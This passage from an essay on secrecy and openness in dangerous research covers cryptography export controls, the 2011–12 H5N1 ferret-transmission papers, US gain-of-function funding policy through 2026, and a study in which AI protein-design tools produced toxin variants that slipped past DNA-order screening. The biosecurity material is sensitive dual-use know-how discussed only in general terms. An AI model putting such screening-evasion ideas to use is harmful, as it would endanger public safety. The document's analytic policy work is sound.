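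The scheme did science little harm, but it's hard to tell how much it helped security. Authors who distrusted the NSA could stay away, and their papers may have been the ones it most wanted to see. The agency itself worried that a "blockbuster" could slip through if a journal was ready to print it before the review was over. Arguably the two biggest blockbusters had already come out in 1976 and 1977.

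Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would work in other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. One government agency knew the subject thoroughly and used it every day. A field with thousands of authors and no such agency would struggle to find reviewers, let alone ones its authors would trust.

### Classification as the main control

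Wallerstein's history was an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the National Academies report of 1982. Its panel proposed leaving most university research open and classifying the small part that was plainly dangerous. It used its four criteria to define a narrow grey area between the two. For research in this area, a contract could require authors to send papers to the sponsoring agency at the same time as to a publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel thought that a broader policy of "security through secrecy" would slow American science and leave the country less secure.

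President Reagan largely accepted this in September 1985, when he issued NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It relied on classification to restrict federally funded work of this kind, so officials had to make a formal decision about particular information. This left less room for agencies to restrict research through hints or vague clauses in grants.

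Scientists had fought for the policy. The AIP editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called it a milestone but warned that the "proof of the pudding is in the eating". The article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that the directive's wording contained a loophole. The directive allowed restrictions imposed by existing statutes, including the arms export law that Meyer had cited in 1977.

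### How a conversation can be an export

Under American export rules, showing or explaining controlled technical data to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Officials have applied the idea to scientific meetings. In February 1980 the Commerce Department barred foreign scientists from a conference in California on new computer technology. It relented after the State Department objected, but put conditions on what speakers could tell the foreign scientists.

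Taken far enough, this reasoning makes any publication an export, since foreigners can read American journals. In 1980 the House committee noted that this view was gaining ground, and that it implied only a ban on publication could stop such exports. Governments have since applied export rules to a virology paper and to AI models.

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes two licensing systems. The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed goods with both civilian and military uses. The government treated all encryption as a munition. A company therefore needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was nearly impossible for software sold through shops.

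The two systems also treated very differently premise 4, that withholding works because others are slow to supply the same thing. Commerce officials had to consider whether foreign buyers could get similar goods elsewhere, while the State Department could refuse a licence even if the buyer would end up with the same thing anyway. In 1981, Walling and colleagues had recommended a stricter test. They would have controlled only leading-edge products that were significantly better than anything foreigners sold, and left talks and papers alone.

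### Key lengths

Officials chose key length as the way to distinguish harmless encryption from dangerous encryption. A k-bit key has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion values. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed that products with keys of up to 40 bits could get quick approval.

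Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer could then crack a 40-bit message in about a month. At that speed, a 56-bit DES key would have taken 2^16 times as long, or about 5,500 years. But computers kept getting faster. If their speed doubles every 18 months, the permitted key has to grow by one bit in that time to give the same protection. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

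The NSA minded even encryption as weak as 40 bits because, as Diffie and Landau explain, an eavesdropper has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. When few people use encryption, an encrypted message looks interesting. If everyone uses it, even badly, the eavesdropper has to store far more and choose almost blindly.

The limits rose in steps:

| From | Longest key that could get easy approval | Main conditions |
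|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Approved ciphers only |
| End of 1996 | 56 bits | The company promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys |
| End of 1998 | 56 bits | One technical review |
| January 2000 | No limit for retail products | One technical review, and no sales to embargoed countries |

The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where it was legal to use any cipher. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, the two had to work together, and foreign customers could see that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everybody. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value export control at least as much for this effect at home as for its effect abroad. If so, officials were using the power Congress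 had given them over foreign trade to get some of the domestic control it had refused them.

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would give Americans a stronger cipher with an 80-bit key. In exchange, officials would hold a copy of each key so that police with legal authority could listen in. Nearly everyone who sent in comments opposed the proposal, but the government adopted the standard in February 1994. Hardly anyone bought the chip.

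### PGP and the source code cases

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It was free and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and soon after its release in 1991 people were copying it around the world over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year whether he had illegally exported a munition. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government didn't challenge the book, and in January 1996 prosecutors dropped the investigation without explanation.

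The engineer Philip Karn had already asked the State Department the same question. In 1994 officials told him that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in it. When he asked about a disk containing the same code, they ruled that the disk was a munition. He sued and lost in 1996, but an appeals court later sent the case back because the rules had changed.

Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. When he was a graduate student at Berkeley, the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish a small encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The government asked for a rehearing. That September the court withdrew the panel's decision so that more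 judges could consider the case, but the export rules changed before they heard it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course's website. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mostly does things and only occasionally expresses ideas. But in April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it left open whether security interests could justify the licensing rules.

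These cases make it harder to separate a finding from a working system, because people can read source code as an explanation of a method and anyone with the right software can turn it into a tool. The State Department had tried to separate the two by allowing the book and banning the disk, but a foreigner with a scanner could copy the code from the book to a disk in an afternoon or two.

### Why the controls gave way

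In 1996 the National Research Council published a report on encryption policy at Congress's request. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members held security clearances and heard the government's secret evidence. The committee concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without that evidence, and that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them, and letting companies export 56-bit DES products easily.

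Later that year President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. His order expressly exempted encryption from the test of foreign supply, which the move could otherwise have brought in. The officials who had run the old system moved to Commerce too. In July 1997 the NSA and the FBI were still arguing publicly for limits on the strength of exported encryption, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997).

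The government announced in September 1999 that it would drop most of the limits, and published the new rules on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after one review. Anyone putting freely available source code online only had to notify the government. Some licensing remained, mainly for specialised products going to foreign governments.

The courts probably had less influence on the change in export rules than the dates suggest. The Bernstein ruling came in May 1999, only four months before the announcement, and losing the rehearing would have embarrassed the government. But the ruling covered source code that people published to share ideas. It would not have freed companies to sell finished software abroad, which most of the change concerned. The court cases do help to explain why the government treated public source code so leniently.

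Commercial pressure explains more. Businesses were starting to sell over the internet, and their customers wouldn't send card numbers without protection. European and Asian firms were willing to supply what American firms couldn't. Diffie and Landau point out that in 1950 export controls had cost American companies little, because they had few foreign customers for the controlled goods. By the 1990s most of the customers were foreign, and the controls cost the companies more each year. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen them.

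The NSA had also changed its mind by the late 1990s, when it supported looser export rules, according to Susan Landau's *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). By then the part of the agency that protected communications was quietly working to make civilian networks more secure. In 1977 Inman hadn't understood who would want encryption apart from governments and drug dealers, so he went to California to ask. Researchers told him about the computer networks that businesses would soon be using.

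In this episode, premise 1 was true but the conclusion didn't follow. Stronger encryption helped people with something to hide, and its spread made work harder for police and spies. But as computers improved, the number of people who needed its protection grew faster than the harm. A rule that tied secrecy to capability alone would have required more and more secrecy even as the case for openness grew stronger.

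Inman later said that the agency had lost less foreign traffic than he had feared, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption even though it was available. Hellman added that those who did use it often made mistakes that let eavesdroppers in. This is reassuring only about the first few decades, because phones and messaging services made strong encryption automatic in the 2010s. Police forces have complained about it ever since. By then Inman had come to share Hellman's view of the danger. Asked in 2014 what he would do differently, he said he would have worried less about protecting the agency's intelligence collection and more about how soon the researchers could make their systems available. He cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm that weak civilian security can cause.

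No one involved had the clear authority that premise 5 calls for. The NSA knew most about the danger, but it had a stake in secrecy and little power over publication. The Commerce Department spoke for industry, Congress threatened to act, and judges disagreed with each other. The process was untidy and slow, and it kept the encryption in American products weak for most of a decade after strong encryption was freely available. The government eventually relaxed the controls, in large part because companies and researchers were free to complain in public.

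### What GCHQ and IBM had kept secret

In 1980 Inman testified that none of the cryptographic ideas coming from outside the government were new, and that the government or its collaborators had examined each of them years before. The House committee thought this was virtually impossible to prove. He turned out to be partly right, at least about public-key encryption.

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. Soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson found the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ classified all of this work, so outsiders had to rediscover it, which took about six years for the general idea and about four for Cocks's method.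 They did so without any leak, and the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen no classified material.

GCHQ got little from its head start. It had no urgent use for the methods, which were slow on the computers of the time, and the people who would need them most were strangers doing business over networks that barely existed. Academics discovered the methods later but saw what they were for. This fits Arthur Kantrowitz's complaint that secret organisations overlook things, though GCHQ overlooked the use of its discovery rather than the discovery itself.

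The other secret lasted longer and probably did more for security. IBM designed DES, and the NSA influenced the final version. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. It also helped with the cipher's internal tables, and neither it nor IBM would explain how they chose them. Critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables. In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of slightly different messages. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well.

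In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the company's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had built DES to withstand it. They kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because the technique worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if they had published it. The technique stayed secret for about sixteen years, a long time for a result that no physical barrier or scarce material protected. Presumably the NSA used it on foreign codes in the meantime, though it has never said so.

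Designers elsewhere kept building ciphers that were vulnerable to an attack they had never heard of. The silence also damaged trust in DES. The agency had pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher, while the secret changes to the tables had made it stronger. Outsiders couldn't check whether the table changes were harmful, so they were suspicious of those as well as the shorter key.

GCHQ had even less reason to stay silent once Diffie and Hellman had published, since foreign governments could read the methods in any good library from 1977. The agency still did not acknowledge the work of Ellis, Cocks and Williamson until it released its account in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. By then others had received the credit. Even Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, from the NSA's history office, credits Diffie and Hellman's paper with introducing the ideas.

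## Withholding the details of a result: the bird flu papers and after

GCHQ could keep its mathematicians quiet because it employed them, but nobody had that power over the two groups of virologists who, by 2011, had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. No government had classified their work, one group was in the Netherlands, and both had already sent papers to journals. An American advisory board proposed publishing the main finding and giving the details only to vetted experts. Officials dropped the idea within four months, and by the summer of 2012 the journals had published both papers in full.

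The dispute is a good test of premise 2, that past some point publishing helps misusers more than defenders, because well-informed people read the same papers and disagreed about whom publication would help more. It also tests premise 5, since it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

### What the two groups found

A gain-of-function experiment gives an organism a new property. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, points out that such experiments are everyday practice in biology and that most of them worry nobody. The controversy is about a small number that make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread or let it infect new hosts. Scientists do these to predict how a virus might evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre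 at the University of Minnesota that runs a news service.)

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and hardly ever passes from one person to another. About 60% of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died, though doctors are more likely to notice severe cases than mild ones. Virologists didn't know whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo separately showed that relatively few genetic changes could let bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets because the disease affects them somewhat as it affects people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, had funded both studies.

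Neither study showed that the altered viruses would spread between people. A World Health Organization (WHO) report, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), described them as proof-of-principle experiments. The experiments weren't designed to measure how easily the viruses spread or how ill they made the animals, and they gave no estimate of how likely the same changes were in nature. Still, the results gave governments that had thought of H5N1 as a disease of poultry workers a reason to prepare for a pandemic, and the methods sections would interest anyone who wanted to start one.

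### The advisory board's compromise

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, advises the American government on biological research that people could misuse. In the autumn of 2011 the government asked it to look at both papers. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 20 December the Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the advice and asked the authors and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to follow it. The department said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

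This plan combined redaction with controlled access. In theory, health officials would get the warning, flu laboratories would get the data, and attackers would get neither the methods nor the genetic details. The board's members, who had been unanimous, explained their reasoning in *Science* at the end of January. They thought full publication would do more harm than good, mainly because the possible harm was so large. They said nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before, and they compared their position to that of the nuclear physicists of the 1940s.

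The physicists, however, had fewer people to reach. Gregory Breit's committee wanted to send sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, most of whom soon worked for the same government. Public health laboratories all over the world could use the flu data, especially those in the countries where H5N1 was killing birds and people.

Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal would probably comply if the government created a system for legitimate researchers to get the data, according to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. "I wouldn't call this censorship," he added. *Nature* set the same condition, so the government had to create the system before it could expect either journal to redact anything.

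On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily among mammals, and on experiments with the ones that already did. NIH and other American agencies said they would observe the pause too. It eventually lasted a year. The pause addressed the danger that one of the viruses might escape from a laboratory, which redacting the papers could not do, but it did not settle what the journals should print.

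### Why controlled access failed

The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to look for a practical solution. Most were flu researchers, according to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Fouchier and Kawaoka were there to explain their work. Under tight security, the participants read the full and redacted papers side by side, then tried to work out how controlled access would operate.

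Someone would have to decide who could receive the details, and someone else might have to supervise those decisions. The details would have to reach laboratories in many countries without leaking. National laws differed, and no existing body was responsible for such a system. The participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, since the experiments used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the information. They preferred to publish the papers in full after a delay to explain the work to the public and review the safety of the laboratories.

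The objection about familiar methods is weaker than it looks, because redaction was meant to stop people who could follow instructions but couldn't write them, not scientists who could fill in the gaps. The meeting's report doesn't estimate how many such people there were. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the experiments should never have received funding, told Butler that restricting the papers would achieve little because many flu researchers had already seen them. That objection is hard to answer, since Fouchier had already announced his results at a conference in Malta by the time the board met.

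There was also a diplomatic argument against redaction. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted an agreement to share flu viruses and the resulting benefits. Ten days after the board's advice became public, WHO warned that the new research must not undermine that agreement. Countries that had sent their viruses abroad might stop doing so if an American committee decided whether their scientists could read the results. An NIH official later said that redaction could make the United States appear to be withholding health information from the regions most at risk.

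Participants in the Geneva meeting said that a system for controlling access to dangerous biology might be needed in future but would take careful thought and an international agreement. They rejected it because nobody could build one in the weeks available, with two finished papers waiting at the journals. The journals held off publishing, and legal scholar David Fidler noted that the meeting hadn't broken the deadlock, since the American government still disagreed with it.

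### The reversal

At the government's request, the board met in private on 29 and 30 March to reconsider. By then the authors had revised their papers. The board also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was changing in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

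Both sides gave their reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). They disagreed about two matters of fact:

| | The majority | The minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not, because the virus didn't seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the virus spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain |
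| Would the data help health officials? | Yes, they might improve the monitoring of wild viruses and the choice of vaccines | Not soon, because monitoring was too slow to use them and natural strains might evolve differently |

On the first point, the majority had some new evidence from the Fouchier group's revised paper, which the minority had also read. The paper made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air hadn't died of it. Alberts explained that the virus killed ferrets only when researchers put very high doses into their windpipes (CIDRAP, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, 2012). That makes the virus less frightening than many people had imagined in December, but it doesn't settle what would happen in humans.

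The minority had the stronger argument on the second point, at least for the near future. Laboratories could compare wild viruses with the published changes only if someone collected samples quickly and sequenced them, and in many affected countries nobody did. The majority itself said only that the data "may" help and that the idea needed more research.

So the board couldn't get a clear answer from premise 2. Its members accepted much the same test, whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits, but they split two to one because they read the science differently. The board also made an exception to its own advice, saying that Fouchier should leave out any further information he had that would let someone build a virus both highly dangerous and airborne.

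The members' options had also changed between December and March. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had concluded controlled access was too difficult and had more or less withdrawn the option. Members had to choose between full publication and none. A member who wanted in December to publish the warning and restrict the details could therefore vote for full publication in March without having changed their mind about the danger. The board still called for a way to share sensitive results with vetted people, and described the need as critical.

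Ebright thought the board had simply been practical, since much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

### The charge of bias

Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP and was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, thought the meeting had been unfair. In a letter to NIH dated 12 April, which someone leaked to *Nature*, he wrote that its agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained that too many of the experts did this kind of research and so had an interest in the result. Nobody who did front-line flu monitoring had come to say whether the data would be useful. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had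 ever attended.

He also thought that dropping controlled access only postponed the problem. He had heard that Fouchier already had another result that might be harder to publish safely, and he asked, in effect, what the government would do with the next paper if it wouldn't redact this one.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, answered it point by point on 25 April, as CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports. She said the agenda was meant to produce a rigorous discussion. According to her, NIH had sent it to members a week beforehand and found no comments from Osterholm and no suggestions of other experts to invite, though he said he had recommended several. She said officials from WHO and the Department of Agriculture had represented flu monitoring, and many members had told her the briefing was thorough. She added that the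 board's members were impartial experts and that Osterholm had put some of the supposedly missing arguments to them in person.

Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement over the invitations or judge the briefing, but Patterson's other answers on procedure are fairly convincing. She didn't really answer the complaint about controlled access. She said that the government was still working on a system for sharing sensitive results, and that Osterholm was confusing the board's narrow task with the larger problem. But the larger problem was why the board's task had become so narrow. NIH had also paid for the research and ran the meeting, and its director would advise on the result. That doesn't prove bias, but it explains why a dissenter would suspect it.

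The government accepted the board's advice. In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins said that he and the health secretary agreed both papers should appear in full. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's in the first week of May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed Kawaoka's paper until about four and a half months after the board's first advice, and Fouchier's until about six months after it. No known attack has used either paper since, but attacks with engineered viruses are so rare that this is weak evidence of who was right.

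### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier needed permission from a second government. The Dutch authorities had learned of the problem from the American debate, and according to van der Bruggen they saw an export licence as the only tool they had. European export rules exempted basic scientific research, but the Dutch government decided that a manuscript being sent to an American journal was a controlled export. No European government had demanded a licence for a journal article before.

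Fouchier refused, saying his group would never apply for an export permit for a scientific manuscript. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He was risking up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest, and the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the licence on 27 April 2012, a week after the American decision.

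Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, because it wanted a ruling that scientists didn't need such licences. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that judges should read the exemptions narrowly, and that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without saying whether it was correct. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had nothing to sue about because it had received its licence, so the lower court should never have taken the case.

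As in the *Progressive* case, the courts never gave a final answer on the law. A Dutch scientist with a similar paper could avoid prison by applying for a licence, but once the government granted it, no court would rule on whether it had been necessary. To get a ruling, a scientist would have had to publish without a licence and be prosecuted. The government had also asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences how to handle such research. The academy delivered its advice in November 2013, including a proposal for a small permanent advisory board, but van der Bruggen noted that the government had not officially replied by August 2015.

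### From the journal to the grant

American officials concluded that the journal was the wrong place to intervene. On 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting, the government published a policy requiring its agencies to review the research they funded on listed pathogens and toxins. If a project could be misused, the agency could ask for changes to the experiments or agree with the scientists in advance on how to report them. In serious cases it could request redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. NIH had already reviewed its projects and found fewer than ten that needed more attention.

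Then the worry shifted from misuse to accidents. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten samples of smallpox and sent out a dangerous strain of flu. None of these incidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it hard to argue that good laboratories never have accidents. In October the White House announced a pause on new grants for gain-of-function work on flu and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

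The pause lasted until December 2017. Under the framework that replaced it, a panel in the health department reviewed, before funding, proposals for work that could reasonably be expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. A policy issued in May 2024 combined this system with the older one for dual-use research, and was due to take effect a year later. But on 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding of what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the order superseded the 2024 policy and that the agency would no longer accept applications for such work.

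The order called for new rules within months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed and no new rules had been issued. GAO notes that members of Congress had introduced three bills in February and March 2025, before the order. One would ban grants for some of this research, and the other two would set up an independent board to approve it.

The U.S. government issued the rules more than a year after the order, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. The policy, in force in late 2026, replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects and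 reviving an extinct pathogen. If it is unclear whether a project falls under the ban, a single independent body must review it and recommend whether to fund it. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

Older rules used lists of pathogens. The new policy covers any microorganism that can cause harm, so scientists must predict what their experiment might do instead of checking a list. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would very probably fall under the ban, since they were designed to make a dangerous virus spread among mammals.

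The policy asks much less of authors and journals. Journals "should consider" a review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks. A grant can also carry conditions about sharing information, such as telling a journal about the work before submitting a paper. This provision resembles the 60-day clause in Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant. It gives the government some control over publication that it lacked in 2011, because the scientist agrees to the condition before there is a result to argue about.

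The transition was unfinished that autumn. Under NIH's 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials had flagged in 2025 would stay on hold until NIH had its own guidance and the review body existed. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the body and until 17 November to issue the guidance. In September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused.

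### Whether it is better to act earlier

In 2012, after the board had tried to redact finished papers, Ebright called the review of proposals "critically important." The board agreed that scientists and funders should spot the problem early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to print. Early review has several advantages. An experiment that nobody has done has no results to leak, and nobody has spent years on it or described it at a conference. Stopping it also removes the risk of an accident, which redaction doesn't reduce. For a virus that spreads through the air, that risk may be larger than the risk of an attack. Early review also makes it easier to settle who may decide, a question nobody could answer in 2012, because a funder has authority over its own money.

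But refusing the grant goes further than the tightening argument, which lets the research go on. It keeps the knowledge from defenders too, and in 2011 even the board that wanted to redact the papers thought the main finding was valuable. The American Society for Microbiology made this objection to the 2026 policy, saying that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

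Early review also depends on prediction. Premise 3 requires people to recognise a dangerous result before they publish it, but a funder has to recognise one before the experiment is done. This was easy for the bird flu papers, because the experiments were meant to produce the dangerous property. It's much harder when a new property is a side effect. A funder who wants to catch those cases has to review a wider range of work, including more that is harmless.

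The American suspensions seem to have been broad. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction among scientists, says that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Officials also stopped some antibody work that had no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said that the new policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

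Lipsitch's criticism is the more useful one. Under a footnote to the policy's definition of banned research, officials should weigh medical benefits against possible harm, so applying the ban requires the same judgement that split the advisory board in 2012. The independent body will now make that judgement before the experiment, with less information but also less pressure and more time. Ebright's main complaint about the 2012 rules was that nobody independent checked the agencies' decisions, and the new policy improves on that.

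For experiments meant to make a pandemic virus more dangerous, acting early is clearly better than trying to censor the paper. Officials tried censorship in 2012 under about the best conditions they could hope for, with only two papers, cooperative editors and authors who agreed to wait, and it still failed. The case for acting early is weaker for the much larger number of projects that might produce something dangerous by accident. For those, careful review of work on a short list of pathogens may do more good than a broad ban.

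Funding rules also can't reach private research, which the 2026 policy leaves to future legislation, or stop dangerous pathogens from arising naturally. They leave out most work done on a computer, too. The policy lets scientists use software to design new biological agents as long as they don't propose to make them and no country or entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI in biology without banning its use. A group of officials is to monitor the field. In these areas, somebody may still have to decide what to do with a finished result.

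### A toxin from a patient

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the first found in about forty years. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins didn't seem to work well against this one. No funding rule could have prevented the discovery, since the doctors were trying to find out what had made the baby ill.

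The authors published two papers describing the toxin but withheld its genetic sequence. They had consulted several federal agencies, and the journal waived its rule that authors must put sequences in a public database. The authors said they would release the sequence once there was an effective treatment. Because anybody can find out whether a treatment works, this was a much better condition than the one in the physicists' cable of 1939, which would have held papers back until it was certain that no harm could follow.

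The condition was met sooner than people expected, and embarrassingly, by an antitoxin that already existed. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the bacterium's genome at the end of 2014, and in 2015 a team led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin after all, which was a hybrid of two known types. The secrecy had therefore protected the public from a smaller danger than it seemed. It had probably also helped to hide this, because other laboratories couldn't easily check the California team's claims while that team controlled the sequence and the bacteria. Robert Merton's point that publicity exposes honest mistakes also applies to mistakes about danger.

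### Protein designs behind a committee

The second case concerns a flaw in DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could get round this screening. They had used such tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of toxins and other worrying proteins. The screening programs missed many of them because they no longer looked enough like the originals. The team never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

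They treated the problem as computer security researchers treat a software flaw. Before publishing, they privately warned the makers of the screening software, who improved their programs. The improved programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to be harmful. The paper describes the problem and the repair in general terms, and access to the riskier data and code is controlled.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, decides who gets the withheld material. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. The material is divided into tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous ones. *Science* accepted the arrangement before it printed the paper, and the authors arranged funding to keep it running.

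This is close to what the advisory board had wanted for bird flu and couldn't get. It was easier to build, partly because the authors started before they had a paper at a journal and no ministry had to agree. The people who most needed the details were a few makers of screening software, who already had them, whereas the flu data would have had to reach health laboratories on every continent. There was also a defence that could be repaired within months. A system that suits DNA screening might still fail for the next flu paper.

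Access here depends on who the reader is rather than on a change in the world. An approved applicant can get the data at once, but someone the committee turns down may never get them. The organisation can release material more widely when it stops being sensitive, but it has to judge when that is, without a test as clear as a working antitoxin. The arrangement also gives a private committee, which no electorate or government appointed, a power over scientific results that the American government decided in 2012 it couldn't practically use.

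## Proving a result while hiding the method: quantum attacks on encryption, 2026

It is usually hard to test premise 4, that withholding works because others hold back too or are slow to rediscover the result. A group that rediscovers a secret may also keep quiet about it. In one 2026 case, however, the start and end of the secrecy are both known. On 31 March, Google announced a way to break a common kind of encryption with a quantum computer using fewer resources than before. It proved that it had the method but didn't reveal it. On 1 June, a French researcher published a method that needed about the same resources.

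### Estimates for a machine that doesn't exist

A large quantum computer could solve a few problems that are impractical for ordinary computers, including the two that protect most public-key encryption. One is factoring large numbers, which RSA relies on. The other concerns elliptic curves, whose points can be added by a fixed rule. A user starts from a public point P, picks a secret number k and publishes Q = kP, the sum of k copies of P. Computing Q from k is quick, but recovering k from Q might take an ordinary computer billions of years.

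In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for both problems. For elliptic curves, it computes uP + vQ for a huge number of pairs u and v at once. Because Q = kP, the result is always (u + kv)P, so it repeats in a pattern that depends on k. The last step of the algorithm extracts k from that pattern.

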